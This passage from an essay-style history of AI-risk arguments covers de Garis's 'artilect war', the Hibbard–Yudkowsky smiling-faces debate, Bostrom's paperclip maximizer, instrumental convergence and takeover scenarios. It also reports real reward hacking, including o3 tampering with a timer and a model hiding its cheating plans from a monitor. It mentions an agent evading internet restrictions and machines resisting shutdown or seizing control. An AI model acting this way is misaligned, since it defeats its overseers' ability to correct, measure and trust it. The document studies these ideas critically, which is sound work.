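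He also relied on informal votes at his lectures, where roughly half the audience usually favoured building artilects despite the risk, compared with the 10% or so he had expected. People who attend such lectures may be unusually interested in the technology, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis noticed that most of them were as torn as he was, which makes them unlikely to fight for either side.

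The opponents of a technology have also rarely had the power to wage war over it. When the English Luddites broke machines, the government sent soldiers against them. De Garis expected American and Chinese defence ministries to compete in building intelligent soldier robots, which would put the strongest armies on the Cosmist side. His Terrans overcome this disadvantage by taking over a world government, which in 2001 he considered unlikely in the next few decades but in 2008 considered likely by mid-century. The writer Giulio Prisco, quoted in Abbott's *Transhumanism's Dark Side* (2012), was confident that Cosmists would not start a war because people were gradually becoming gentler, but in de Garis's account the Terrans attack first.

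A government would be a more plausible attacker than a movement. It would already have the weapons, and it might bomb a rival's laboratory if it learned that the rival was about to finish a superhuman machine. It would not need to oppose AI in principle and might even be building its own. Such a conflict would be closer to Vinge's arms race than to de Garis's war of beliefs.

De Garis based his death toll on past wars. He counted 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The first two figures imply a twentyfold increase in about a century, and another such increase after 1945 would give 1 to 2 billion. Three wars are very little evidence for a trend. Even if the trend is real, it indicates only how many people a major war might kill, not whether there will be one. The most destructive weapons may also make governments more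 reluctant to fight.

### Pauses and refusals in 2026

By 2026 people were arguing publicly over whether to slow AI down, but they had not divided into Cosmists and Terrans. Some of the calls for restraint came from people building AI. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, head of its competitor OpenAI, promised to do the same.

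Anthropic wrote in August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. These decisions show that competing companies will sometimes pause work. They are closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to the permanent, inspected limits that Joy wanted, because each company chose what to pause and when to resume. A pause of a few weeks also does not show whether a company would hold back for years while its rivals continued.

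Joy's plan would also need governments to enforce it. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press and CBS News reported. He and six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it had no legal force.

The president's refusal fits de Garis's expectation that governments would be reluctant to hold back such a valuable technology. He predicted a war late in the century, so the absence of one in 2026 doesn't disprove his prediction. But Amodei and Altman, who were building the machines, were asking for outside evaluators, the kind of compromise de Garis thought could not last.

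## Hibbard and Yudkowsky: a machine taught to value smiles

Bill Hibbard shared Joy's fear of intelligent machines but doubted that voters would ever ban them, because wealth without work was too tempting. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed making the machines love people instead. He wanted the law to require this of every intelligent machine, and expected the public to approve, as it approves of safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He thought such machines would arrive within about a century. A book with the same title followed in 2002. From 2003 he and Yudkowsky argued, mostly by email, over whether machines designed to love people would destroy them.

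Hibbard rejected fixed rules such as Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought a learning machine needs values, meaning signals that encourage some behaviours and discourage others, as pleasure and pain do in animals. Programmers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and gestures. They would then build this ability permanently into a more intelligent machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were not. This machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and good predictions would count as rewards.

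Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, since their deaths would raise the average. He took a mother as his model, because she values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. A loving machine might also force its company on people, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it. Above all, he thought it should have no interests of its own, because people could never separate its interests from theirs.

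### Two rules that fit the same examples

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a drug causing euphoria would satisfy this reward, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight if it tried. By 2006, in a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing, Yudkowsky had replaced the mannequins with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

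The objection depends on two rules that agree in every training example. Rule A rewards the machine when a person is happy, and Rule B rewards it when something is shaped like a smile.

| Situation | Rule A: happy people | Rule B: smile shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A person hears good news and smiles | Reward | Reward |
| A person hears bad news and frowns | No reward | No reward |
| The machine builds a tiny smiling face | No reward | Reward |

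Suppose training consists of a million cases like the first two. Both rules get every case right, so the programmers can't tell from the results which rule the machine has learned. The third situation never comes up, because the machine cannot yet build such faces. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves the same way under either rule.

The rules give different results once the machine can make new cases. If all 8 billion people smile, it earns 8 billion rewards under either rule. If a tiny face weighs a billionth of a gram, a tonne of material is enough for 10¹⁵ of them. Under Rule B these earn 125,000 times as much reward as all of humanity smiling, so the machine gains more by using material for tiny faces than for people.

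Yudkowsky compared this to a story about researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting connections between simple units, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognise cloudy days. He could find no first-hand report of the experiment, which may never have happened. But a network could make this mistake, and so could a larger one trained on the same photographs.

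In a June 2006 email, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that learns from 15 labelled examples, three of smiles and 12 of dogs, cats, boats and cars. It later encounters 18 new things, including real smiles, smiley faces, galaxies and tiny factories. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort 18 things into smiles and non-smiles, and the first 15 labels do not logically rule out any of them.

Most of these ways are absurd, and a learning program that favours simple rules would avoid them. But Rule B is simple too, perhaps simpler than Rule A. The example shows that a machine could learn the wrong rule, but not how likely this is, which depends on the learning method and the variety of the training examples. Hibbard's machine would also monitor voices, gestures, health and wealth. A rule about smile shapes alone would fit those signals badly, although a powerful machine might learn to fake them too.

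### Technical and philosophical failure

In the finished chapter, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished two kinds of failure. In a technical failure, a program runs as written but doesn't do what its makers expected. In a philosophical failure, the makers aim at the wrong thing, so they do harm even if the program works. He presented the tiny faces as a technical failure, because the programmers think they have taught the machine Rule A when they have taught it Rule B.

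Better training would not remove the whole danger. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes a 2011 passage in which Yudkowsky supposed that programmers had somehow excluded every tiny picture and doll. The machine would then fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. If the programmers wanted a machine that produces smiling human faces, it works and they chose their target badly. If they wanted happiness and used smiles as a sign of it, the program has again failed to do what they expected. This distinction matters in practice because better examples can correct a badly learned rule but cannot help someone who has chosen the wrong target.

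Yudkowsky had made his own proposal in 2001, in a book-length document called *Creating Friendly AI*. The Alignment Forum's page of the same title summarises it as a study of how to structure a benevolent machine's goals, not of what the goals should be. The Singularity Institute's guidelines, which drew on the document, called for the machine to model the process that had led people to create it, so that it could use their intentions to correct their mistakes. Such a machine might work out that its programmers had labelled smiles only because they cared about happiness, and drop Rule B by itself. Eventually it would study people closely enough to distinguish between what all humans share, ordinary variation, and individual personality, and base its altruism on the first two.

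In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard pointed out that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. The machine could apply the full definition of friendliness only after becoming superintelligent, and until then its programmers would choose its values. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete. He thought a young machine shouldn't act in the real world, but that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmers said. By June 2006 he could think of hardly any positive proposals in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, and he had no working alternative to Hibbard's design, despite his strong objection to it.

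### Who would choose the values

Hibbard's main concern was that wealthy organisations could interpret the undefined words to suit themselves. He expected the most powerful machines to run on computers costing 5 billion dollars, not 5,000. The owners would give these machines their own values, which meant profit for companies and political and military power for governments. Researchers with better intentions might make the breakthroughs, but they would publish them, sell them or lose them to a government that forbade publication. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

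Yudkowsky and his Institute hoped to guide how a machine reflected on its own thoughts, whereas Hibbard relied on its values and its teachers. He wanted the teachers to be well-adjusted people whom the public could monitor, and to pass the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons.

Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was doing so by accident. He argued that nobody yet knew how to give a machine the values they had chosen, so anyone fighting over those values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He doubted that officials could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He also couldn't write rules that would protect researchers who didn't understand the problem well enough to write those rules themselves. If powerful organisations owned influential machines that could not rapidly improve themselves, he might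 dismiss the dispute over them as ordinary politics.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the key difference between Hibbard's side and Yudkowsky's was the speed of takeoff. In a hard takeoff the first machine's design matters most, whereas in a soft one the aims of the owners and the laws that restrain them matter more.

The two dangers can also exist together. A company must solve Yudkowsky's problem before it can give a superintelligence any chosen goal, but solving it doesn't ensure that the company will choose a goal that benefits everyone. Yudkowsky trusted that anyone with a deep enough understanding to build a Friendly AI would also find a fair way to represent humanity. Hibbard thought, based on history, that relying on such good intentions was dangerous.

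In 2004 the Institute proposed a theory called Collective Volition, under which the machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the removal of the undefined words but complained that the theory still discounted politics. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, then asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design without government action. He had found a real gap, because a safe design protects people only if other builders adopt it or someone stops them from building anything else. Hibbard was also right about ownership, since in 2026 the most capable systems come from a few companies that use computing centres costing billions of dollars.

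### Whether an intelligent machine could make the mistake

Hibbard thought the tiny mannequins were a problem only for a stupid machine. In his 2003 answer to Yudkowsky, he argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world rather than simply pursuing whatever brings an immediate reward. That model would connect human happiness with family, freedom and worthwhile work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby's simple responses to its mother's warmth, milk and smiles grow into a much richer love for her. Hibbard enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

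The example shows that simple rewards can develop into richer values in people. But some people take drugs that bring pleasure directly, even when they understand the harm. Similarly, a machine following Rule B could use its better model of the world to find easier ways to make smile shapes.

In June 2006 Hibbard sent Yudkowsky three objections to the draft chapter: it confused his idea with the army's network, assumed a poor implementation, and attacked a design he had since replaced. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) made the second objection more sharply, arguing that the scenario needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He also accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

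Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell the two faces apart, but argued that it might still put them in the same category, just as a gallery visitor can tell a painting from a photograph and call both portraits. He also rejected the idea that the machine would read its code, see the error and refuse to carry it out. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so there is no separate mind inside to object. In his scenario, once the machine could make tiny faces, it would make enough of them to outweigh the programmers' frowns.

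Hibbard had meanwhile given up the permanent recogniser. In a 2004 paper he proposed two learning processes. One would keep revising the machine's definition of happiness according to whether people agreed with it, and the other would learn to make people happy by that definition. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would reappear, because the machine might build tiny loudspeakers that chirped approval and treat this as human agreement. Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously on what is human, and that a machine would learn to classify things as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

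This answer assumes that the reward depends on real agreement. If it depends only on signs of agreement, the same examples fit two more rules, "people agree" and "something makes agreeing noises." Continued learning still offers some protection in a soft takeoff, because the two rules may give different results in minor cases while people can still correct the machine.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger design, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human. It counts dead people as completely unhappy, so it gains nothing by killing the miserable, and it gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. It combines people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to increase or reduce their number. Yudkowsky compared these changes to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic* and did not examine them. He could fairly object that assuming such accurate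 recognition meant assuming the technical problem had been solved. But that assumption made the design a good test of whether Hibbard had chosen the right target.

Hibbard (2012) eventually found the flaw himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he concluded that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose that keeping someone satisfied takes 100 hours of work a year, and that altering the person's brain takes 500 hours but reduces the yearly work to one hour. After just over five years, the alteration has saved more work than it took. This is a philosophical failure, because it could happen even if the machine knew exactly what a human is and measured satisfaction correctly.

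Hibbard never accepted the argument about tiny faces, which he now called moot, but he had come to agree that his original design was unsafe and replaced it. The Singularity Institute gave the paper describing the new design a prize for work on AI safety, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's index of his writings. In December 2012 he became a research associate of the institute, which he had criticised for almost a decade.

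Loosemore still found Hibbard's earlier reply reasonable, and suggested that a machine could contain code to check its plans against the programmers' intentions. He quotes a 2011 passage in which Yudkowsky liked this idea but warned that a machine trying to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do this before consulting them. The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. Rewiring their brains first would break a rule to ask before acting, but it might be the best way to follow a rule to maximise their approval.

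Loosemore also argued that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning could be wrong, so it would take the programmers' protests seriously. That should be true of a machine trying to discover what they want. But a machine whose only goal is to produce smile shapes can accept that it has misunderstood the programmers and carry on, because its goal doesn't depend on what they intended.

### Knowing a value and pursuing it

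By 2023 there was better evidence for Hibbard's view that machines could learn how people classify things. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released that year, could judge many everyday moral situations much as an ordinary person would. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, argued that this counted against earlier claims by Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. In his reading, they had expected it to be very difficult to specify a function that rates outcomes as people do. Developers now had something close to such a function, and anyone could question and test it. Barnett did not say they thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

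Yudkowsky replied that he had always been concerned with getting human values into a machine's preferences rather than into its model of the world. His MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger had summed up the distinction in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

The 2006 emails partly support each of them. Yudkowsky accepted then that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, and he mocked the hope that it would obey people because it knew what they meant. But his example of the 15 labels is about a machine that learns the wrong category from too few cases. That problem has shrunk because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. A language model can explain why a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces would not be happy. But this is a poor test of its understanding, because the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky is on the web, where developers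 collect training text.

Developers can also use a language model to score the behaviour of another machine, which is close to what Hibbard wanted from his recogniser. The scorer must then be right even about the unusual cases the other machine finds or creates. Suppose it wrongly approves one plan in a million. People who check a thousand plans at random have a 0.1% chance of finding a mistake. A machine that searches ten million plans will find about ten that are wrongly approved, and will choose one of them if it scores higher than every plan that was rightly approved. A scorer can therefore pass ordinary tests and still be unsafe as a target for a powerful search.

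### Models that exploit their scoring

Recent models have found such mistakes in programs that score their work. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). "Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster, and the model tampered with the timer instead. o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set. METR suspected this was because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

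METR also asked o3 whether its behaviour in such a case had matched the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. This supports Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett, because o3 could recognise what the user wanted even though it had done something else. But training may have taught o3 only tricks that had worked on similar tasks, rather than a lasting desire for high scores.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that wrote out its plans to cheat on programming tests. When they penalised it heavily for writing such plans, it learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat, which made the cheating harder to see. Both "does not cheat" and "does not write about cheating" had fitted the training signal, much like the two rules about smiles.

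Yudkowsky feared a failure that would stay invisible until the machine was too powerful to stop. These cases are more encouraging because the models exploited their scoring while people could still catch them and repair the tests. But the repairs help only with cheating that people detect, and cheating has already made the models' abilities harder to measure.

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. The scores alone don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, so someone has to examine the attempts and decide whether the model did the work or only satisfied the scorer.

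## Bostrom's paperclips: catastrophe from an arbitrary goal

In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. Paperclips became the standard example of an arbitrary goal, one that has nothing to do with what people care about. By contrast, the smiling faces in Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard were at least a bad copy of something people want.

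### From park benches to paperclips

In 1998, Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build a machine whose goal was park benches. If superintelligences normally shared their makers' values, predicting the distant future would mostly mean predicting which values the most influential people would hold when the first superintelligence arrived. In December 1998, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that a superintelligence should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally.

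By 2003 Bostrom could explain why someone might build such a machine. A well-meaning team of programmers could make a big mistake in designing its goals. The paperclip scenario therefore didn't require a very strange builder, as the park benches had seemed to. Bostrom listed two other ways to go wrong. The builders might make the machine serve only themselves, or it might create a "false utopia" that looked desirable but lacked something essential to human flourishing.

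Bostrom did not explain what sort of mistake would give a machine the goal of making paperclips. He suggested handling badly worded requests by asking the superintelligence what people had really meant, but this works only if the machine already has the goal of doing what they meant.

Yudkowsky gives a different account of where the example came from. In a 2018 interview, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, he said that as far as he knew he had been the first to say "paperclips", though it could have been Bostrom. The earliest known message using the example is one Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list in March 2003, about five months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany. People usually write conference papers months in advance, so the dates don't settle who used it first. The editors of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*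 page first credited conversations between the two men and later credited Yudkowsky alone.

The two accounts also differ over the example's purpose. Yudkowsky recalled answering someone who thought people should not stand in the way of smarter minds, because those minds would create something worthwhile. He replied that a machine might end up with a more or less random utility function, and that the best outcome under that function might be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He chose paperclips as something that even a person with very broad sympathies would consider worthless.

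In a common retelling, a company puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter in a 2025 book, attributes this version to Bostrom. In his paper, however, nobody asks the machine to run a factory. It ends up turning the Earth into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky objected that the first general AI would come from a research laboratory, where nobody would be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worried that the researchers might be unable to give it any goal of their choosing.

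The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* calls these two readings "outer" and "inner" alignment failure. An outer failure occurs when people give the machine the wrong goal, and an inner failure occurs when it develops a different goal from the one they gave it. Clearer instructions would help only with an outer failure. Bostrom's brief remark about a design mistake fits either.

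### Whether intelligence limits the choice of goals

Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic has four premises: almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, an agent protects its goal, resources help with nearly every goal, and the first superintelligence may have no rival. If all four are true, a single mistake in the goal could be fatal and permanent.

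Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the first premise the "orthogonality thesis". He argued that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it seeks for its own sake. The name compares intelligence and goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

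In the 2018 interview, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a being from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would become extremely good at making them, and would still grow food and do research along the way. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well.

In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests that a world committed to making paperclips might be "surprisingly rich". It would contain a great deal of science and engineering. But the machine would keep these only while they increased the number of paperclips, and they might be worth little if nobody was there to enjoy them.

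Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily act morally, although some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and want to act on them. He drew on David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom did not think his thesis depended on Hume being right, because a machine might have a stronger desire that overrode its moral beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. He also discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Bostrom wrote that this preference may be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

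A critic writing in Econlib (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and assumed that the more technical statements of the thesis meant roughly the same thing. Those statements, that a machine could have almost any goal, are much stronger, since a machine with a narrower range of possible goals could still fail to be nice. The weaker claim is enough for the paperclip scenario if harmful goals are likely and not just possible.

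Bostrom's thesis does not show how likely an advanced AI is to have goals that conflict with human values. Goertzel tried to fill this gap in 2010, after complaining that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Singularity Institute's fears. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he reconstructed the argument roughly as follows. Unless its builders can prove their design friendly, an advanced AI will probably go through a hard takeoff. It will then probably end up among the vast majority of possible minds, which don't fit human values. But engineers don't pick minds at random. They try many designs and keep the ones that behave usefully, which rules out most of the strange minds but may not rule out one that behaves usefully while it is weak.

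### Whether ethics could come with learning

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) tried to show that a superintelligence might become ethical without anyone planning it. He began by asking what counts as a paperclip. Programmers would have to decide about staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips too flimsy to use and clips in a computer simulation. They could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. If something counts as a paperclip only when a person might use it, the machine has a reason to spare some people and some paper.

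It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. A machine can learn that mining is a good way to get paperclips by checking whether mining leads to more of them. To learn that paperclips are the wrong goal, it would need some further standard, and that standard would then be its real goal. Petersen's solution was for the machine to seek coherence. It would look for the version of its goal that best fitted its other beliefs and aims, with all of them open to revision.

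Petersen then argued that coherence leads to concern for others. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves. Because software can split and copy itself, a superintelligence would see no sharp distinction between its future self and a descendant, or between its past self and its designers. It would therefore interpret its goal in light of its designers' intentions, and those intentions in light of other people's. He thought it plausible that reconciling everyone's goals in this way is ethical reasoning.

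The step from descendants to designers is the hardest to accept. A planner needs its descendants to cooperate because they will carry out its goal. Its designers have already done their part, so it loses nothing by disregarding their intentions unless it already cares about them. Coherence alone doesn't produce that care, and Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could try to maximise suffering.

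Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has six steps, so if they are independent and equally likely, each would have a probability of about 82%. He also admitted that the argument might not cover simple goals. Programmers might be able to specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, leaving the machine nothing to learn about its goal. Bostrom thought simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values, so the exception covers some of the cases he feared most.

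### Whether a machine would keep its goal

The second premise is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that changed his values. In 2003 Bostrom presented this reasoning mostly as good news, because a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately stop being friendly. But the same reasoning implies that a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would resist programmers who tried to correct it.

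By 2012 Bostrom had found exceptions in which a machine might change its own goals. A machine that wants to make a deal with partners who can inspect its goals may give itself the goal of keeping its promises, so that they will trust it. It may also discard part of a goal if that part is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it takes up. Neither exception offers people much protection from a paperclip maker, which would change its goal only if it expected the change to lead to more paperclips.

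Petersen used Parfit's man to argue that this premise limits the first one. He took up the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concluded that Hortense fails to preserve her goals and is therefore a poor planner even by Bostrom's standard. His argument counts against goals that reverse every week, but a machine that wants paperclips every day has no such conflict.

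A more serious doubt is whether a mind needs one top goal at all. Bostrom admitted that people have many competing drives and ideals, and might have no top goal, so his argument need not apply to them. He applied it to a machine with an explicit top goal, and recommended building superintelligence that way so that its friendliness would last, though the same design would also preserve a mistaken goal. Today's language models, which developers train rather than program rule by rule, have no such explicit goal.

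In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by working against itself. A system that started with conflicting drives and could improve itself would therefore tend to make its preferences consistent. This doesn't show that one drive would displace the others, since consistent preferences can still balance many goals.

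### Why almost any goal would need resources

Omohundro was mainly concerned with the third premise. He argued that even a robot designed to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because each of these would help it win. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any advanced AI unless its designers counteracted them.

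Bostrom accepted the idea but thought the word "drive" misleading, since people have good reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it. He preferred to speak of instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals would converge on. He discussed five of them, along with circumstances in which each might not apply.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it may not help |
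|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | Copies with the same goal can do the work |
| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will continue the work | Partners will deal only with an agent that adopts a new goal |
| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | It has good advisers, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it saves |
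| More resources | Almost any project can use matter and energy | Rivals already own them, or collecting them costs too much |

The sea squirt is an example of the third exception. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. In the 2018 interview, Yudkowsky illustrated the first instrumental goal by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

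Bostrom argued that the desire for resources might have no natural limit. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use distant stars to power computers and defences for that planet. Once it had invented a self-replicating spacecraft, it would need to build and launch only one successful craft to begin collecting those distant resources.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested these claims in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory to work out what an agent with random desires would tend to choose. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, as Bostrom had predicted. It would also tend to leave less to chance and to prefer choices that gave it more options later. But he found no general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concluded that his results gave at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction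 of catastrophe.

In a simple example, which is not Gallow's, an agent with random preferences chooses between two doors. One leads to a single outcome and the other to a choice among three, so the agent's favourite outcome is behind the second door three times out of four. Resources also give an agent more options, so some tendency to acquire them might follow indirectly. But a tendency of three in four is far weaker than Bostrom's prediction that almost any superintelligence without rivals would want unlimited resources.

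Bostrom's defenders can answer that real machines won't have random desires. More matter and energy can help produce paperclips, digits of pi and mathematical proofs. Companies also build machines for long projects, where staying switched on and gathering materials are useful. But they usually set a budget and a deadline too. If training also taught machines to care about those limits, it would weaken their tendency to keep acquiring resources.

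### A sensible goal without a limit

The paperclip scenario combines two problems, a worthless goal and the unlimited pursuit of it. An example that writers credit to Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, has only the second. A machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, takes over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the task. Muehlhauser (2012) cites a 1984 work by Minsky among early writings on machines whose rules had unintended consequences.

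Bostrom used a similar case in *Existential Risks* (2002), a year before his paper on paperclips. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person in the process. According to the Alignment Forum page, a much more valuable goal could also lead to catastrophe. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by instantly vaporising every human being.

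The mathematician in Minsky's example does want a proof, so a better goal would not have helped. The mistake was to leave out everything else the mathematician cared about. A limit on the machine's means would have prevented the disaster, and it would also make a paperclip machine harmless. With only the steel in one warehouse to use, a paperclip machine would make a useless heap of paperclips and stop.

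It is hard to limit a machine by giving it a modest goal. Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Suppose that the chance of an undetected mistake is one in a thousand, and that each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The tenth inspection would reduce the risk by less than one in a trillion, but the machine would still have a reason to do it.

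In Bostrom's example, the machine's goal includes no penalty for checking. If each inspection counted as a loss equal to a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the machine would stop after three. A small penalty for effort would therefore solve this problem if the machine measured its effort correctly. Otherwise, it might build a second machine to do the checking and count that as no effort.

### Whether the first superintelligence would have rivals

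Even a machine whose goal requires the whole Earth can do little harm if others can stop it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that the first superintelligence might have no rival, and that the last step to it from roughly human-level AI might take days. The machine could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Like Vinge, Bostrom doubted that locking it up would help. He cited some preliminary evidence from Yudkowsky's informal experiments, in which a human played the machine.

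Bostrom put this premise forward as a possibility, and the argument depends heavily on it. In 2012 he wrote that other superintelligences would complicate a machine's reasons for seeking resources in ways nobody yet fully understood. A machine with strong rivals might do better by trading with them than by fighting. He pictured a machine that calculates digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as this brings it more digits, but turns on them when it expects to gain more digits by destroying them.

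How soon the machine tried to seize control would depend on how much it valued additional digits. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines his machine as one that values paperclips in proportion to their number and to how long each one lasts, so the trillionth is worth as much as the first. Suppose a machine that values digits similarly can get 10²⁰ by cooperating or 10³⁰ by seizing control, and gets none if it tries to seize control and fails. Trying to seize control is the better bet if the chance of success is more than one in ten billion.

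A machine that cared less and less about each extra digit would be much more cautious than the first machine, which is almost impossible to deter. If 10²⁰ digits gave it 90% of the satisfaction it could ever have, it would need a 90% chance of success before it attacked. People wouldn't share either machine's goal, but they could keep the second one peaceful by giving it a modest share of the world's resources and making an attack fairly risky.

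The Alignment Forum page also describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden leap in intelligence. If society relied on AI for more and more of its work, a machine barely more capable than the others might take over the rest with a fairly narrow trick. Gradually handing power to machines would then make a misspecified goal more dangerous.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed badly programmed machines among many existential risks. He sorted the risks into four groups according to how humanity would lose its future, and named the groups partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". His definitions of the groups refer to "posthumanity", his term for a civilisation with abilities far beyond those of people today.

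| Group | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | A sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life from Earth | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered disease |
| Crunches | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that halts technological progress |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives in a very narrow and undesirable form | Takeover by an upload, flawed superintelligence, a repressive global regime |
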